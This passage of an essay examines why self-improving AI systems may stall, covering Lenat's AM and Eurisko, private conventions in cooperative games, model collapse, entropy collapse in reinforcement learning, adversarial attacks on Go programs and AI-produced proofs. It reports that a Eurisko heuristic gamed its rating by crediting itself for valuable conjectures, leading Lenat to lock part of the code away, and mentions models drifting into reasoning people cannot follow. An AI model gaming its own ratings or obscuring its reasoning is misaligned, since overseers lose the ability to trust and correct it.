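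In most agents the language model is a module, and developers replace it often. What the agent has built around the old model may not suit the new one. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) cites STOP, a program that uses a language model to improve other programs and itself. Its improved version helped with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. Those models may have been too weak to use it, so this is only weak evidence that the program had become specialised.

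Freezing a module protects it from bad edits, but it can also limit everything that depends on it. In one version of the *Darwin Gödel Machine*, the agent that edited the coding agents stayed fixed. The coding agents improved in the early rounds, but their gains quickly tapered off.

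## Can a system's own concepts and conventions block further discovery?

A fixed interface limits what one part of a system can pass to another. The concepts a system invents can similarly limit what it discovers, because it looks for new patterns in the terms it already has. The best-documented early case is AM, a program Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1970s to discover mathematics.

### From sets to prime numbers

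AM started with 115 simple concepts, such as sets, lists and equality, and 243 heuristics, which are rules of thumb for what to try next. It had no concept of a number. It kept a list of possible tasks, each with reasons for doing it, and worked on whichever task had the best reasons.

One chain of discoveries began when AM looked for pairs of equal lists and found very few. One of its heuristics was to loosen any test that almost everything fails, so AM loosened equality in several ways, including "has the same length". It then found that it could make any two lists of the same length equal by replacing every item with the letter T. Both (apple, pear, plum) and (dog, cat, cow) became (T, T, T). Lenat renamed these collections of Ts "numbers".

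AM then applied its old operations to the new objects. Merging (T, T) with (T, T, T) gives five Ts, which is addition. It found multiplication, reversed it to get a number's divisors, and grouped numbers by how many divisors they had. The numbers with exactly two divisors are the primes. AM found that numbers with exactly three divisors, such as 4, 9 and 25, were all squares of primes. It also conjectured that every number is a product of primes in only one way, and that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which is known as Goldbach's conjecture. AM couldn't prove any of this, since Lenat had programmed nothing about proof into it.

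In his own assessment, *Evaluating AM* (1978), Lenat counted 200 new concepts. He thought about 130 were reasonable to explore, including about two dozen significant ones, and called the rest "real losers". For example, AM took the operation of composing two operations, composed it with itself, and then composed the result with itself, producing an operation that takes five operations as inputs.

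AM progressed from sets to numbers and then to divisibility, where it stalled. Lenat blamed a lack of suitable heuristics more than a lack of computing power. AM's heuristics were good enough to take it a few levels beyond sets, but it couldn't write new ones for the subjects it reached.

### Short definitions and long ones

Lenat's next program, Eurisko, treated heuristics as concepts too, so that it could improve them by the same methods. For years the results were terrible. In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat concluded that the problem was the language he had written the heuristics in. He and John Seely Brown also developed this explanation in a separate article.

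AM worked on mathematical ideas only indirectly, by editing short programs in the language Lisp that each tested whether something was an example of a concept. For example, the test for a "set of sets" checks that something is a set and that every item in it is a set. Changing "set" to "list" throughout gives the test for a "list of lists", which is also a sensible concept. Because Lisp has deep roots in mathematics, a small change to a short program often produced another useful mathematical idea.

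Heuristics lacked this relationship with Lisp. Each had an "if" part and a "then" part, many of which ran to more than a page of code, so a small edit usually made the rule useless or worse. AM's concepts had developed the same problem. As AM built new concepts from old ones, their definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and its edits stopped producing good results.

Concepts that take more building blocks to express are harder to find. Suppose a language has 20 building blocks. There are 20² = 400 ways to put two of them in order, but 20⁶ = 64 million ways to put six in order. A program that tries combinations will soon find any concept that takes two blocks but may never find one that takes six, even though the language can express both.

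Lenat fixed this with a better language for heuristics. He replaced the two large parts with dozens of small labelled slots, such as one for what a rule prints when it finishes. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and Eurisko's edits began to work. Its best-known success was in Traveller, a war game in which players design fleets of spaceships. Most opponents brought about 20 large ships. Eurisko brought 96, most of them slow and heavily armoured, and won a US national tournament in 1981. The organisers changed the rules, and it won again in 1982 with a different design.

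Lenat had helped by checking Eurisko's rules after about every 12 hours of computing and removing the bad ones. He gave himself 60% of the credit. When he applied Eurisko to mathematics, it found no powerful new heuristics for set theory or number theory. He suggested that people had already explored these subjects too thoroughly, or that he had organised the program's mathematical knowledge too rigidly.

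### The rule that worked only once

Ken Haase of MIT rebuilt much of AM and Eurisko in a program called Cyrano. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1986) agreed that Lisp suited mathematics but thought this was only part of the explanation. A discovery program keeps adding to the vocabulary it searches with, so its new terms have to be as usable as its old ones. In a follow-up, Haase (1987) called this requirement closure, meaning that the process that forms a program's concepts must be able to take those concepts as inputs.

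Closure can greatly shorten a search by letting a program use the concepts it finds as new building blocks. Suppose a program has 20 blocks and is looking for a six-block concept made of two useful three-block concepts. It can try all 8,000 three-block combinations, pick out the two useful ones and name them. With these added to its original blocks, it has 22 blocks and needs at most 22² = 484 more tries to find the six-block concept, for a total of about 8,500. Without closure, it would have to search up to 64 million six-block combinations.

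Many of AM's heuristics had closure, meaning they could be applied to the concepts they produced. One looked for cases where some, but not most, examples of one concept were also examples of another. It defined the overlap as a new concept, which it could then compare with others in the same way.

CANONIZE, the heuristic that produced numbers, did not have closure. It took a loose relation and a strict one, and looked for a function *f* such that

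*x* and *y* satisfy the loose relation exactly when *f*(*x*) and *f*(*y*) satisfy the strict one

In AM's case the loose relation was "same length", the strict one was "equal", and *f* replaced every item with T.

Haase pointed out that CANONIZE never formed the concept of all lists of the same length. It produced only a stand-in for each group, such as (T, T, T) for the three-item lists. Lenat supplied the missing idea himself when he called the stand-in a number. AM kept no record that (T, T, T) represented a whole group of lists, so none of its later heuristics could use that fact.

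CANONIZE was also much less general than its definition suggests. It could recognise only a handful of loose relations, which came from replacing, reordering, adding or deleting list items. The numbers it had produced were lists of identical items, with too little internal structure for CANONIZE to take them as inputs, and AM used it only once.

A more general version could have grouped the numbers too. For example, 1, 4 and 7 all leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, and mathematicians do arithmetic with such groups. It could also have grouped pairs of numbers: (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6) all represent the fraction ½. Remainders and fractions are new kinds of object, just as numbers were new to a program that had only sets and lists. AM could still study numbers with its other heuristics, which is how it reached the primes, but it had used up its one method for creating new kinds of object.

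Cyrano replaced CANONIZE with a rule that forms the groups themselves, called equivalence classes. The number three becomes the class of all lists with three items. Operations on lists carry over to the classes. Joining a two-item list to a three-item list always gives a five-item list, so joining lists becomes adding numbers. Cyrano stores these classes in the same format as its other concepts, which should allow the same rule to group them again.

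Haase's two papers don't establish that this would have kept AM going. An early version of Cyrano duplicated about half of AM's reported performance, but Haase worked out the idea of closure while building that version, so its results don't test it. In 1987 he still expected the new version to find remainders and fractions "when CYRANO makes sufficient progress", and he had not settled how it should choose among the many possible groupings. He also thought closure alone was not enough, because a program that can always form another concept may spend all its time on useless ones. It also has to improve its rules for choosing among them.

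Other researchers doubted that anyone understood AM well enough to explain its stall. Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, found its techniques obscure despite its impressive performance. Dietterich (1987), in *Lenat's AM program*, counted three explanations from Lenat and his co-authors: AM couldn't create heuristics, its representation stopped fitting its subject, and it lacked everyday knowledge. Nobody had rigorously tested any of them. Dietterich suspected that AM's basic operations produced a lot of interesting mathematics whatever order AM tried them in. He cited a program by Weimin Shen, a student, that had rediscovered addition, multiplication, square roots and logarithms by brute force, without editing the internal definitions of its starting concepts.

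AM is therefore weak evidence for any general law about self-improving systems, although J. Storrs Hall later based a broader argument on programs that stalled like this. Haase's claim about CANONIZE is better supported than the rest, because it follows from the inputs the rule could accept and the outputs it produced. It is less certain that this rule explains why the whole program stopped.

### Signals that only insiders understand

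A system can also invent signals that work well internally but mean nothing to anyone else. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) follows the philosopher David Lewis in defining a convention as a self-sustaining regularity that settles a coordination problem with more than one solution. For example, where everyone drives on the left, driving on the right would work equally well, but a driver who switches alone risks a crash.

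Researchers often study conventions with Hanabi, a card game in which players work together to complete five stacks of cards. Players can see everyone's cards except their own, so they depend on hints from their partners. AI agents usually learn the game by self-play, training with copies of themselves, and they can reach superhuman scores this way. But they may also learn arbitrary conventions, which *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) calls "handshakes". In an example from *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023), the hint "blue" means "play the first card from the left". A new partner would take the hint to be about blue cards.

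A simpler game, used in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026), shows why self-play produces them. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can signal without losing points by turning a light on or leaving it off, or she can give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal.

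If the two agents have trained together, they can settle on a code such as "on means cat" and earn 10 points every time. If they are strangers and each has picked a code at random, their codes will match half the time, and their average score will be

½ × 10 + ½ × (−10) = 0

Agents paired with a stranger should remove the wall instead of signaling with the light, and take a certain 5 points. The light is better only if the chance that their codes match is above 75%. An agent in self-play has no reason to learn this, because its partner always knows the code. An established code is also hard to change, since an agent that reverses it alone turns every gain of 10 into a loss of 10.

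*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) introduced a way to discourage private codes during training. The rules of Hanabi treat all colours alike, so a strategy should still work if the partner's colours are swapped. Using a blue hint to mean "play the first card" fails this test, but using it to mean "this card is blue" passes. According to *The Convention Gap* (2026), agents trained this way scored higher with human partners than ordinary self-play agents. The method requires someone to tell the program which features of the game are interchangeable. Cui and colleagues got competitive results in Hanabi without that information by training agents in a series of levels.

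Newer games have been harder. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods on Overcooked V2, a game in which two agents prepare food together and each sees only part of what is happening. The table gives average scores for two of the kitchens. In the second, partners must work out a convention as they play.

| Method | First kitchen, usual partner | First kitchen, separately trained partner | Second kitchen, usual partner | Second kitchen, separately trained partner |
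|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 172 | 36 | 145 | −81 |
| Other-Play | 149 | 47 | 121 | −3 |
| GPT-6 Astra, writing code | 198 | 191 | 161 | 155 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, writing code | 200 | 196 | 174 | 172 |

For the last two rows, a language model wrote a program to play the game, tested it with a copy as partner, and revised it. As in the first row, the feedback came only from self-play. But the model was told to write a program that would cooperate with independently written partners, and its programs cooperated with them almost as well as with their own copies. The results were similar in Yokai, a cooperative card game. One self-play method scored 7.5 with its usual partner and 1.6 with a separately trained one, while GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 7.5 and 7.3.

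The partners in these tests came from separate runs of the same model, so they probably shared many assumptions. Chirra and colleagues found that programs from different families of models were compatible too. Memorised solutions probably don't explain the results, because GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six kitchens but still beat every earlier method in all of them.

Self-play doesn't have to produce private conventions. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) describes an agent that learned by self-play and did about as well with separately trained copies as with its usual partner. The risk of private conventions is greatest when a system's only goal is to do well with itself. That narrow goal can also leave other weaknesses for outsiders to find, as it has in Go programs.

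General ability doesn't guarantee success with unfamiliar partners either. In the cat-and-dog game, Gemini 3 Pro chose a light to mean "cat" and GPT-5.2 chose it to mean "dog", and each justified its choice as the usual or natural one. When Hayler and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, the share of games in which it removed the wall fell from about 75% to about 5%. In most of the other games, it turned on the light whichever animal it saw, so the light gave its partner no information about the animal.

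Those models are about a year old, and newer models have shown mixed results. Claude Opus 5 removed the wall more often when it reasoned for longer, while GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2. Agents consistently chose the safe 5 points once they had the same short written statement of principles for coordinating with strangers.

All these experiments measured cooperation, and a private convention harms learning only if outsiders have information the system lacks. Suppose two parts of the hospital AI have come to use "blue" to mean "check the kidneys". If another hospital's AI sends a warning about patients whose lips are turning blue, the two parts will order kidney tests, and the system will have learned the wrong thing from evidence it did receive.

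### When reasoning drifts from ordinary language

Something similar can happen inside a single language model. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers train them with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Only the model itself needs to be able to use this reasoning, so the text can become harder for people to follow.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model R1-Zero, which it had trained by reinforcement learning alone, mixed languages in its reasoning. For the next version, R1, the company added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance. Later that year OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published samples of reasoning from OpenAI's o3 that used words such as "disclaim" and "overshadow" where their ordinary meanings made little sense.

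Neither report tested whether this drift makes later learning harder. A researcher could test this by taking copies of a model from before and after reinforcement learning, teaching both a new subject from ordinary textbooks, and comparing how quickly they learn. If the later copy were slower, the cause might still be a general loss of plasticity, so the experiment would need a third copy, trained for just as long but with a reward for plain language. If that copy learned faster than the one that had drifted, the private language would be the likely cause.

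### Slow translation and missing words

A private vocabulary can cause two different problems. The system may have to translate outside information into that vocabulary, or the vocabulary may be unable to express the information at all.

Translation introduces mistakes. If the hospital AI converts each medical term into its own code correctly 95% of the time, it will translate a 10-term lesson without error about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰) and a 50-term lesson about 8% of the time. But the AI can revisit the lesson, compare it with other sources and test it on patients. Translation makes learning slower and takes more resources, but it doesn't limit what the AI can eventually learn.

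A missing distinction does impose a limit. If a system records two situations identically but they call for different answers, no rule that uses only those records can get both right. For example, the hospital AI described earlier has records that can't show which symptom came first. One disease causes fever and then kidney damage, and another causes kidney damage and then fever, so patients with either disease get the same record. If 70% of the patients with that record have the first disease, the AI can diagnose at most 70% of them correctly, even after ten million cases.

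Every useful concept leaves out some detail. A number is useful because (T, T, T) doesn't show whether the three items were fruit or animals. Leaving out detail becomes dangerous when a system keeps its summaries but throws away what they summarised. AM still had its original lists. The hospital AI can recover the order of symptoms from its doctors' notes once it suspects that order matters, but if it has deleted the notes, it will have to start again with new patients.

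AM's limits lay somewhere between these two cases. Lisp can express any computation, so a definition of fractions was always possible. But AM learned only by making small edits, and the definition was too different from its existing concepts to reach that way. This was nearly as limiting as being unable to express fractions at all.

### Learning or designing another vocabulary

There is good evidence that a capable AI can learn a second vocabulary when somebody can write that vocabulary down. Chirra and colleagues gave coding agents a description, in ordinary language, of conventions that human Hanabi players use. The agents turned it into programs that outperformed existing methods when paired with a bot that follows those conventions. The programs were weaker than the best specialised agents when playing with copies of themselves. But when the researchers used the programs to guide self-play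 training, the resulting agents roughly matched the best scores for playing with copies and got the highest scores with bots trained on human games. The language model's weights did not change at any stage.

A system can add a second vocabulary with little extra code because any general-purpose programming language can run programs written in another, with the help of a program called an interpreter. If the interpreter takes 1,000 lines, a concept that takes 50 lines in the new language takes at most 1,050 in the old one. Each further concept adds only its own length, because the system can reuse the interpreter.

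The system still has to acquire the interpreter, so a vocabulary can be easy to learn from others but extremely hard to invent. A system that reads a manual, or talks to someone who knows both languages, may acquire the interpreter quickly. One that relies on trial and error has almost no chance of finding the right 1,000 lines, given that six building blocks already allowed 64 million combinations.

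Eurisko redesigned its own vocabulary in a modest way. When it began to design microchips, its slot for a device's parts filled with dozens and sometimes hundreds of entries. One of its heuristics was to split any kind of slot that held three times the average number of entries, so Eurisko created separate slots for gates, wires and other components. On average, it added a new kind of slot for every seven heuristics it found.

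A missing concept is harder to detect than an overcrowded slot. Nothing in the hospital AI's records would look wrong just because they left out the order of symptoms. The AI would have to notice that its errors had stopped shrinking as it collected more data, and then guess that the problem was in its records and not in the disease. Bayes' rule does not include this kind of check on whether any hypothesis fits well.

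A system that redesigns its concepts also needs a reliable way to judge the new ones. One heuristic in Lenat's program Eurisko earned an almost perfect rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers of any valuable conjecture. Lenat eventually had to put part of the code where Eurisko couldn't change it. When Eurisko tried to modify the code that controlled its own operation, it always introduced a bug. A safer test of a new concept is whether it helps the system predict unseen cases, since a concept can't improve those predictions by changing its own rating.

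Today's language models are much better placed than AM because they begin with the vocabulary of a vast amount of human writing instead of 115 concepts, and they can write and revise programs far longer than half a page. I think a stall like AM's is unlikely in a system that keeps its original data and continues to learn from people and other systems. It is more likely in one that converts everything into a private code, deletes the originals and exchanges information only with copies of itself.

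## Does learning from its own output narrow what an AI can discover?

An AI that learns mainly from its own output generates examples, selects some, and trains on those, which changes what it will generate in the next round. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) gives developers' reasons for training models this way: human data is becoming scarce, expert labour is limited, and models that learn only from people might never surpass them. But each round can lose something that later rounds cannot recover.

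### How rare cases disappear

Suppose the hospital AI has 100 case reports. Eighty describe flu, and the other twenty each describe a different rare disease. The AI learns how common each illness is, then writes 100 new reports, choosing the illness in each at random according to those frequencies. It throws away the old reports and learns from the new ones. Each new report has a 1% chance of describing a given rare disease, so the chance that none of them does is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If none does, the AI gives that disease a probability of zero and never writes about it again.

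On average, about 13 of the 20 rare diseases are left after one round, 9 after two, 5 after five and 3 after ten. But the share of reports about rare diseases stays at 20% on average, because the surviving diseases become more common. If the AI checked only how many of its reports were about something other than flu, it might miss the loss.

The overall loss of variety follows a simple rule. If *N* is the number of reports and *V* is the chance that two randomly chosen reports describe different illnesses, then on average

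new *V* = (1 − 1/*N*) × old *V*

With 100 reports, *V* halves about every 69 rounds. With a million, it halves about every 693,000 rounds, so larger samples slow this decline greatly. But the rarest cases can still disappear quickly. An illness that appears in just one of a million reports has a 37% chance of disappearing in the first round.

### Experiments on model collapse

Researchers call this kind of damage model collapse. *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models* (Zenil, 2026) traces the idea to an older problem with image generators, which could end up producing only a few kinds of picture. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues then showed that language models and newer image generators also lose variety when they train on the output of other models. The models lost the unusual cases first, as in the hospital example.

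The damage can start slowly and then speed up. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) analyses data that follow a bell curve, when every round replaces all the real data with the model's own output. After *T* rounds, the expected distance between the model and the truth is at least

1 − exp(−*T*²*d* ÷ (128π*n*))

where *d* is the effective number of dimensions in the data and *n* is the sample size. Distance here means the largest gap between the probabilities that the model and the truth give to any event. With 100 dimensions and 10,000 samples, this minimum is about 0.2% after 10 rounds, 22% after 100 and 63% after 200.

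Developers rarely train this way. They usually keep human data in the training set and train on only a selection of the model's output. Either step can change the result, and *The Deterministic Horizon* finds that keeping even 1% real data makes a qualitative difference.

Say the hospital AI's 100 reports now include ten about real patients each round. If a rare disease affects 1% of patients, there is about a 10% chance in each round that one of the ten has it. The disease can still disappear from the reports, but it will now come back after about ten rounds on average.

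Selection can improve training data as well as prevent damage. According to *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026), experiments have found that a checked subset of a model's output can be much better training data than the full, unchecked output, and in some settings better than the full set of human-written examples. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) uses a simple statistical model to examine when this works. The result depends on how much data is generated, how strict the checker is, and whether it is biased.

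A biased checker can be worse than none, because it can reliably remove cases that random sampling might have spared. Suppose one report in ten describes the new kidney disease, and a checker accepts every flu report but rejects half of the kidney reports because they look unusual. The odds of a kidney report then halve with each round of training. They start at 1 to 9 and fall to 1 to 9,216 after ten rounds.

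### A theorem about closed loops

Zenil argues that an AI which improves itself with less and less outside help must eventually collapse. In his model of the loop, each round's training data is a mixture:

training data = *α* × outside data + (1 − *α*) × the model's own output

If *α* stays constant and the model learns the mixture perfectly, its error is multiplied by 1 − *α* each round. With 1% outside data, 37% of the original error remains after 100 rounds and about 1% after 460.

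Zenil proves that a model trained without outside data loses variety and that its average output drifts. It loses variety because each round learns from a finite sample of the previous round's output. The average drifts because each round adds a small random error and nothing corrects it. If each round's error is typically about *s*, the total reaches about 100*s* after 10,000 rounds. With 1% outside data, it would level off at about 7*s*.

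Zenil also applies the data processing inequality, the result in information theory that processing a copy of something can't add information about the original. A model that has lost some fact about the world can't recover it from its own output. Having several models learn from each other without outside data wouldn't help either, because they would all come to share the same errors.

The theorem is about imitation in a closed loop, and real training breaks several of its assumptions. The most important assumption is that *α* falls towards zero. Zenil thinks this follows from autonomy, since a fully autonomous AI would need almost no human input. But an AI can get outside data without relying on people, because Zenil's definition of outside data includes feedback from an environment, simulator results and outputs approved by an external verifier. An AI that ran its own laboratory would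 have plenty of such data, and Zenil agrees that the theorem doesn't cover such a system.

The drift also depends on each round adding errors of the same size. If the system doubled its sample every round, the variance of the new error would halve each time, and the total would never exceed twice the first round's variance (1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2). No system could keep doubling for long, but this shows that drift need not grow without limit. The proof that variety disappears assumes that the model gives zero probability to anything missing from its sample. Language models give at least a tiny probability to almost any text, so they should lose rare cases more slowly.

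The information-theoretic argument is correct, but self-training can still make a system much better at working out the consequences of the information it already has, provided that it gets feedback on its mistakes. For example, the rules of chess already determine which moves are best, so practice adds no information in the sense the argument uses. Yet a program given only the rules plays badly until it has practised.

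Zenil accepts this for games and other formal settings, but argues that no perfect verifier exists for open-ended work. If the verifier is a model that learns from the loop, it will degrade too, and if it is a crude rule, the AI will learn to exploit it. These are serious practical problems, but an outside signal doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose a kidney test is right 70% of the time. If its errors are independent, the majority result from 101 tests of the same patient is right more than 99.9% of the time. Repeated checks don't average out errors that the verifier shares with the AI.

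### Training on what already works

Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The program supplies an outside signal, so this isn't a closed loop, but the program can only check attempts the model makes.

Suppose a model uses method A in 98% of its attempts at a type of problem and method B in the other 2%. A works 60% of the time, and B would work 90% of the time. If the model makes 16 attempts at a problem, there is a 72% chance that none of them uses B, in which case the model learns nothing about B from them. If practice on other problems then reduces B's share to 0.2%, that chance rises to 97%. The bandit agent had the same problem when it stopped trying the better arm.

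Researchers track this narrowing with entropy, the measure introduced earlier for how evenly a model uses its memory. Here it measures how evenly the model spreads probability over its possible outputs. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how entropy can fall very low during training, which is called entropy collapse. Models with more severe collapse were also worse calibrated, meaning their confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right.

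Some of the narrowing seems unnecessary. Suppose the model is choosing between two words in a successful answer. Raising the chosen word's probability from 95% to 97% reduces entropy from 0.20 to 0.13, but raising it from 5% to 10% increases entropy from 0.20 to 0.33. In *UloRL* (2025), when researchers stopped training three models on the words in correct answers that they already predicted with high confidence, entropy rose during training instead of falling.

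Simpler remedies have been less successful. Making the model's choices more random postpones entropy collapse but doesn't prevent it, according to work cited in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025). The review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that adding a fixed reward for entropy isn't enough either. The review also describes methods that encourage answers the model has rarely given, which target the missing attempts more directly.

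A model that has found the best method should use it most of the time, so low entropy isn't always a problem. But *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) warns that a model trained only for accuracy may settle on a method that is only better than similar ones, leaving it too little variety to improve further.

### New abilities or sharper old ones?

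If reinforcement learning only makes a model choose its existing good answers more often, it can't take the model far beyond its starting point. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing models before and after such training. They measured pass@*k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts.

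A test with two problems shows why the number of attempts matters:

| | Problem 1, chance per attempt | Problem 2, chance per attempt | pass@1 | pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 2% | 11% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is four times as good with one attempt, but it has lost the second problem completely.

Yue and colleagues found that in mathematics, programming and questions about images, the trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Most of the trained models' successful reasoning was also of a kind that the base models were already likely to produce.

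Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The researchers read each model's reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved in a set of school mathematics questions. The base model had at least one valid argument for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. In programming, a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

Distillation, which trains one model on the output of a stronger one, did add new kinds of reasoning. This suggests the models could still learn, but their own attempts didn't contain the new reasoning they needed to learn from. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to the training methods of the time and think longer training or more interaction with an environment might do better.

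Others replied that the training had been too short. The ProRL researchers argued that models trained for much longer on more varied problems can solve some that their base models never solve. The dispute continued in June 2026, when *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argued that a suitable sequence of training problems can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model.

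Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. Suppose a solution needs three unfamiliar steps, and the base model gets each one right 1% of the time. It will find the whole solution in about one attempt in a million, so training on the full problem will almost never reward it. If the model first practises each step separately until it succeeds 90% of the time, it will solve the full problem in 73% of attempts. The base model could in principle already produce that solution, but as Yue and colleagues point out, even random text would eventually contain the answer given enough attempts. An ability that works once in a million attempts is useless to most systems, so training that makes it reliable has added something in practice.

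The dispute therefore matters more for how a model should train than for whether it can improve. A self-improving AI that trained only on whole problems it could sometimes solve would risk losing the methods it uses less often. It could reduce that risk by measuring pass@*k* at a large *k* as well as its ordinary score, and by keeping older versions for comparison.

### The Go programs that never tested each other

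Self-play in board games also has a reliable outside signal, since the rules determine who wins. It has produced programs that play Go far better than any person, yet amateurs can learn to exploit a weakness in some of them.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), researchers trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, a leading Go program. The opponent learned to set up a ring-shaped group of stones that KataGo misjudged. KataGo still lost even when it searched up to ten million positions per move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, then learned the method and won convincingly against several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

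Self-play hadn't corrected this mistake because both players shared it. A program that doesn't recognize a position as winning is unlikely to play toward it, and an opponent that misjudges the position in the same way will rarely exploit the error. Millions more self-play games could make the program stronger everywhere else and leave the error in place. The program could represent the game and update on its results, but it never generated the evidence it needed to correct the mistake.

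KataGo's developer added positions from these attacks to its training data, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that researchers could adapt their attack each time. One new attacker won 65% of its games against the version from December 2023. KataGo was then trained further on such positions, but another attacker won 56% of its games against the version from May 2024, even when KataGo searched much more deeply. The original attack had been more successful against the undefended program, so retraining made the weakness harder to exploit but did not remove it.

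The retraining results also show that being shown the evidence isn't always enough for a program to learn a general rule. KataGo learned to handle many of the positions it was shown, but it didn't learn a rule that covered new ones. The experiments ended in 2024, so they didn't test more recent programs or training methods.

### Mathematics with a proof checker

The strongest evidence against a general narrowing is the mathematics that AI systems produced in autumn 2026. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, all produced by an internal model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result took, on average, the equivalent of roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems.

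One of these results answered a question about quantum computers that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had helped pose in 2007. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), he writes that the answer was the opposite of what most people in the field had predicted. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, found that the AI's proof used a bizarre new construction and was almost impossible to read without AI help. A model that could only repeat the most common ideas in its training data would be unlikely to find proofs like these.

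In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which had been open since the late 1970s. The problem compares two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. For a table with *a* and *b* in the first row and *c* and *d* in the second, they are

determinant = *ad* − *bc*

permanent = *ad* + *bc*

For a table with 20 rows, both formulas add up about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products. The determinant has a shortcut that takes only thousands of steps. The new theorem rules out a comparable shortcut for the permanent using additions and multiplications. The number of steps needed to compute the permanent this way must eventually grow faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

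Mathematicians had built a research programme, Geometric Complexity Theory, partly to attack this question. Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that Anthropic's proof uses almost none of the programme's geometry and relies partly on diagonalization, a much older technique. The AI had therefore found a way around an approach that experts had spent decades developing. Aaronson writes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that OpenAI's proof seems to use similar techniques. This may be because they offer the easiest route, or because models from different companies tend to produce the same ideas, and two proofs of one theorem aren't enough to tell which.

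Both proofs came with versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean's checks don't depend on the model's own judgment or on how persuasive its writing is, so they provide the kind of outside signal that Zenil's theorem leaves out. Lean can also check far more proofs than people could. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote a complete Lean proof in 11 days, including 29,500 intermediate theorems. A future model could train on such proofs without learning from invalid ones.

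The October release shows what can happen without this protection. OpenAI had published Lean versions of many of the proofs, but not all. Within a day, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error was in one manuscript, and the other two depended on it. If nobody had noticed, a system that trained on its own results could have kept building on the mistake.

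Even in mathematics, people have to make some judgments that a proof checker can't. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research translated into Lean, warns that people still have to check whether each formal statement means what its author intended. Lean would accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. It also can't judge which theorems are worth proving. People had posed the Unique Games Conjecture and VP ≠ VNP long before AI solved them, so these successes are little evidence of whether an AI choosing its own problems would keep finding good ones. Continuing to find good problems was one of the difficulties with AM.

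Other fields have slower and less reliable checks. The hospital AI might wait months to learn whether a treatment worked, and it would never see what would have happened without the treatment. A self-improving AI could therefore keep advancing in mathematics and programming while its mistakes about medicine or politics went uncorrected.

### When people repeat what the AI told them

Continuing to train on human data helps only if people learn some of what they know from sources other than AI. As more people ask AI systems for information, part of what they write will repeat what those systems told them. A developer might believe that half of its training data came from outside its AI systems when much of that half repeated their output.

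Suppose a user's evidence favours a false belief by 2 to 1, and the AI has learned the same odds from users like this one. The user treats the AI's answer as independent evidence and multiplies the two odds to get 4 to 1. The next version of the AI learns 4 to 1 from its users, who multiply that by their own 4 to 1 and get 16 to 1. After four rounds the odds are 65,536 to 1, although nobody has any new evidence. If users gave the AI's answer only a tenth of that weight, the odds would still be above 100 to 1 after 20 rounds.

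*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu et al., 2025) studies how a whole population can become confident in false beliefs, which it calls "lock-in." In its mathematical model, lock-in has two causes, the feedback loop and too much trust in the AI. In its simulations, people's beliefs became less varied before the population locked in, so a loss of variety could serve as an early warning.

They then looked for such a loss in WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and ChatGPT. The range of concepts in the conversations fell around the release of some new versions of the model, and they describe this as partial support for their hypothesis. The evidence is suggestive at best, because new versions may attract different users or encourage different uses, and a narrower range of concepts doesn't show that anyone's beliefs became false or harder to change. A stronger test would be to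 give some people access to an AI and not others, then compare how the two groups' beliefs respond to the same new evidence several months later.

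## Can an AI rewrite itself into a form that cannot learn?

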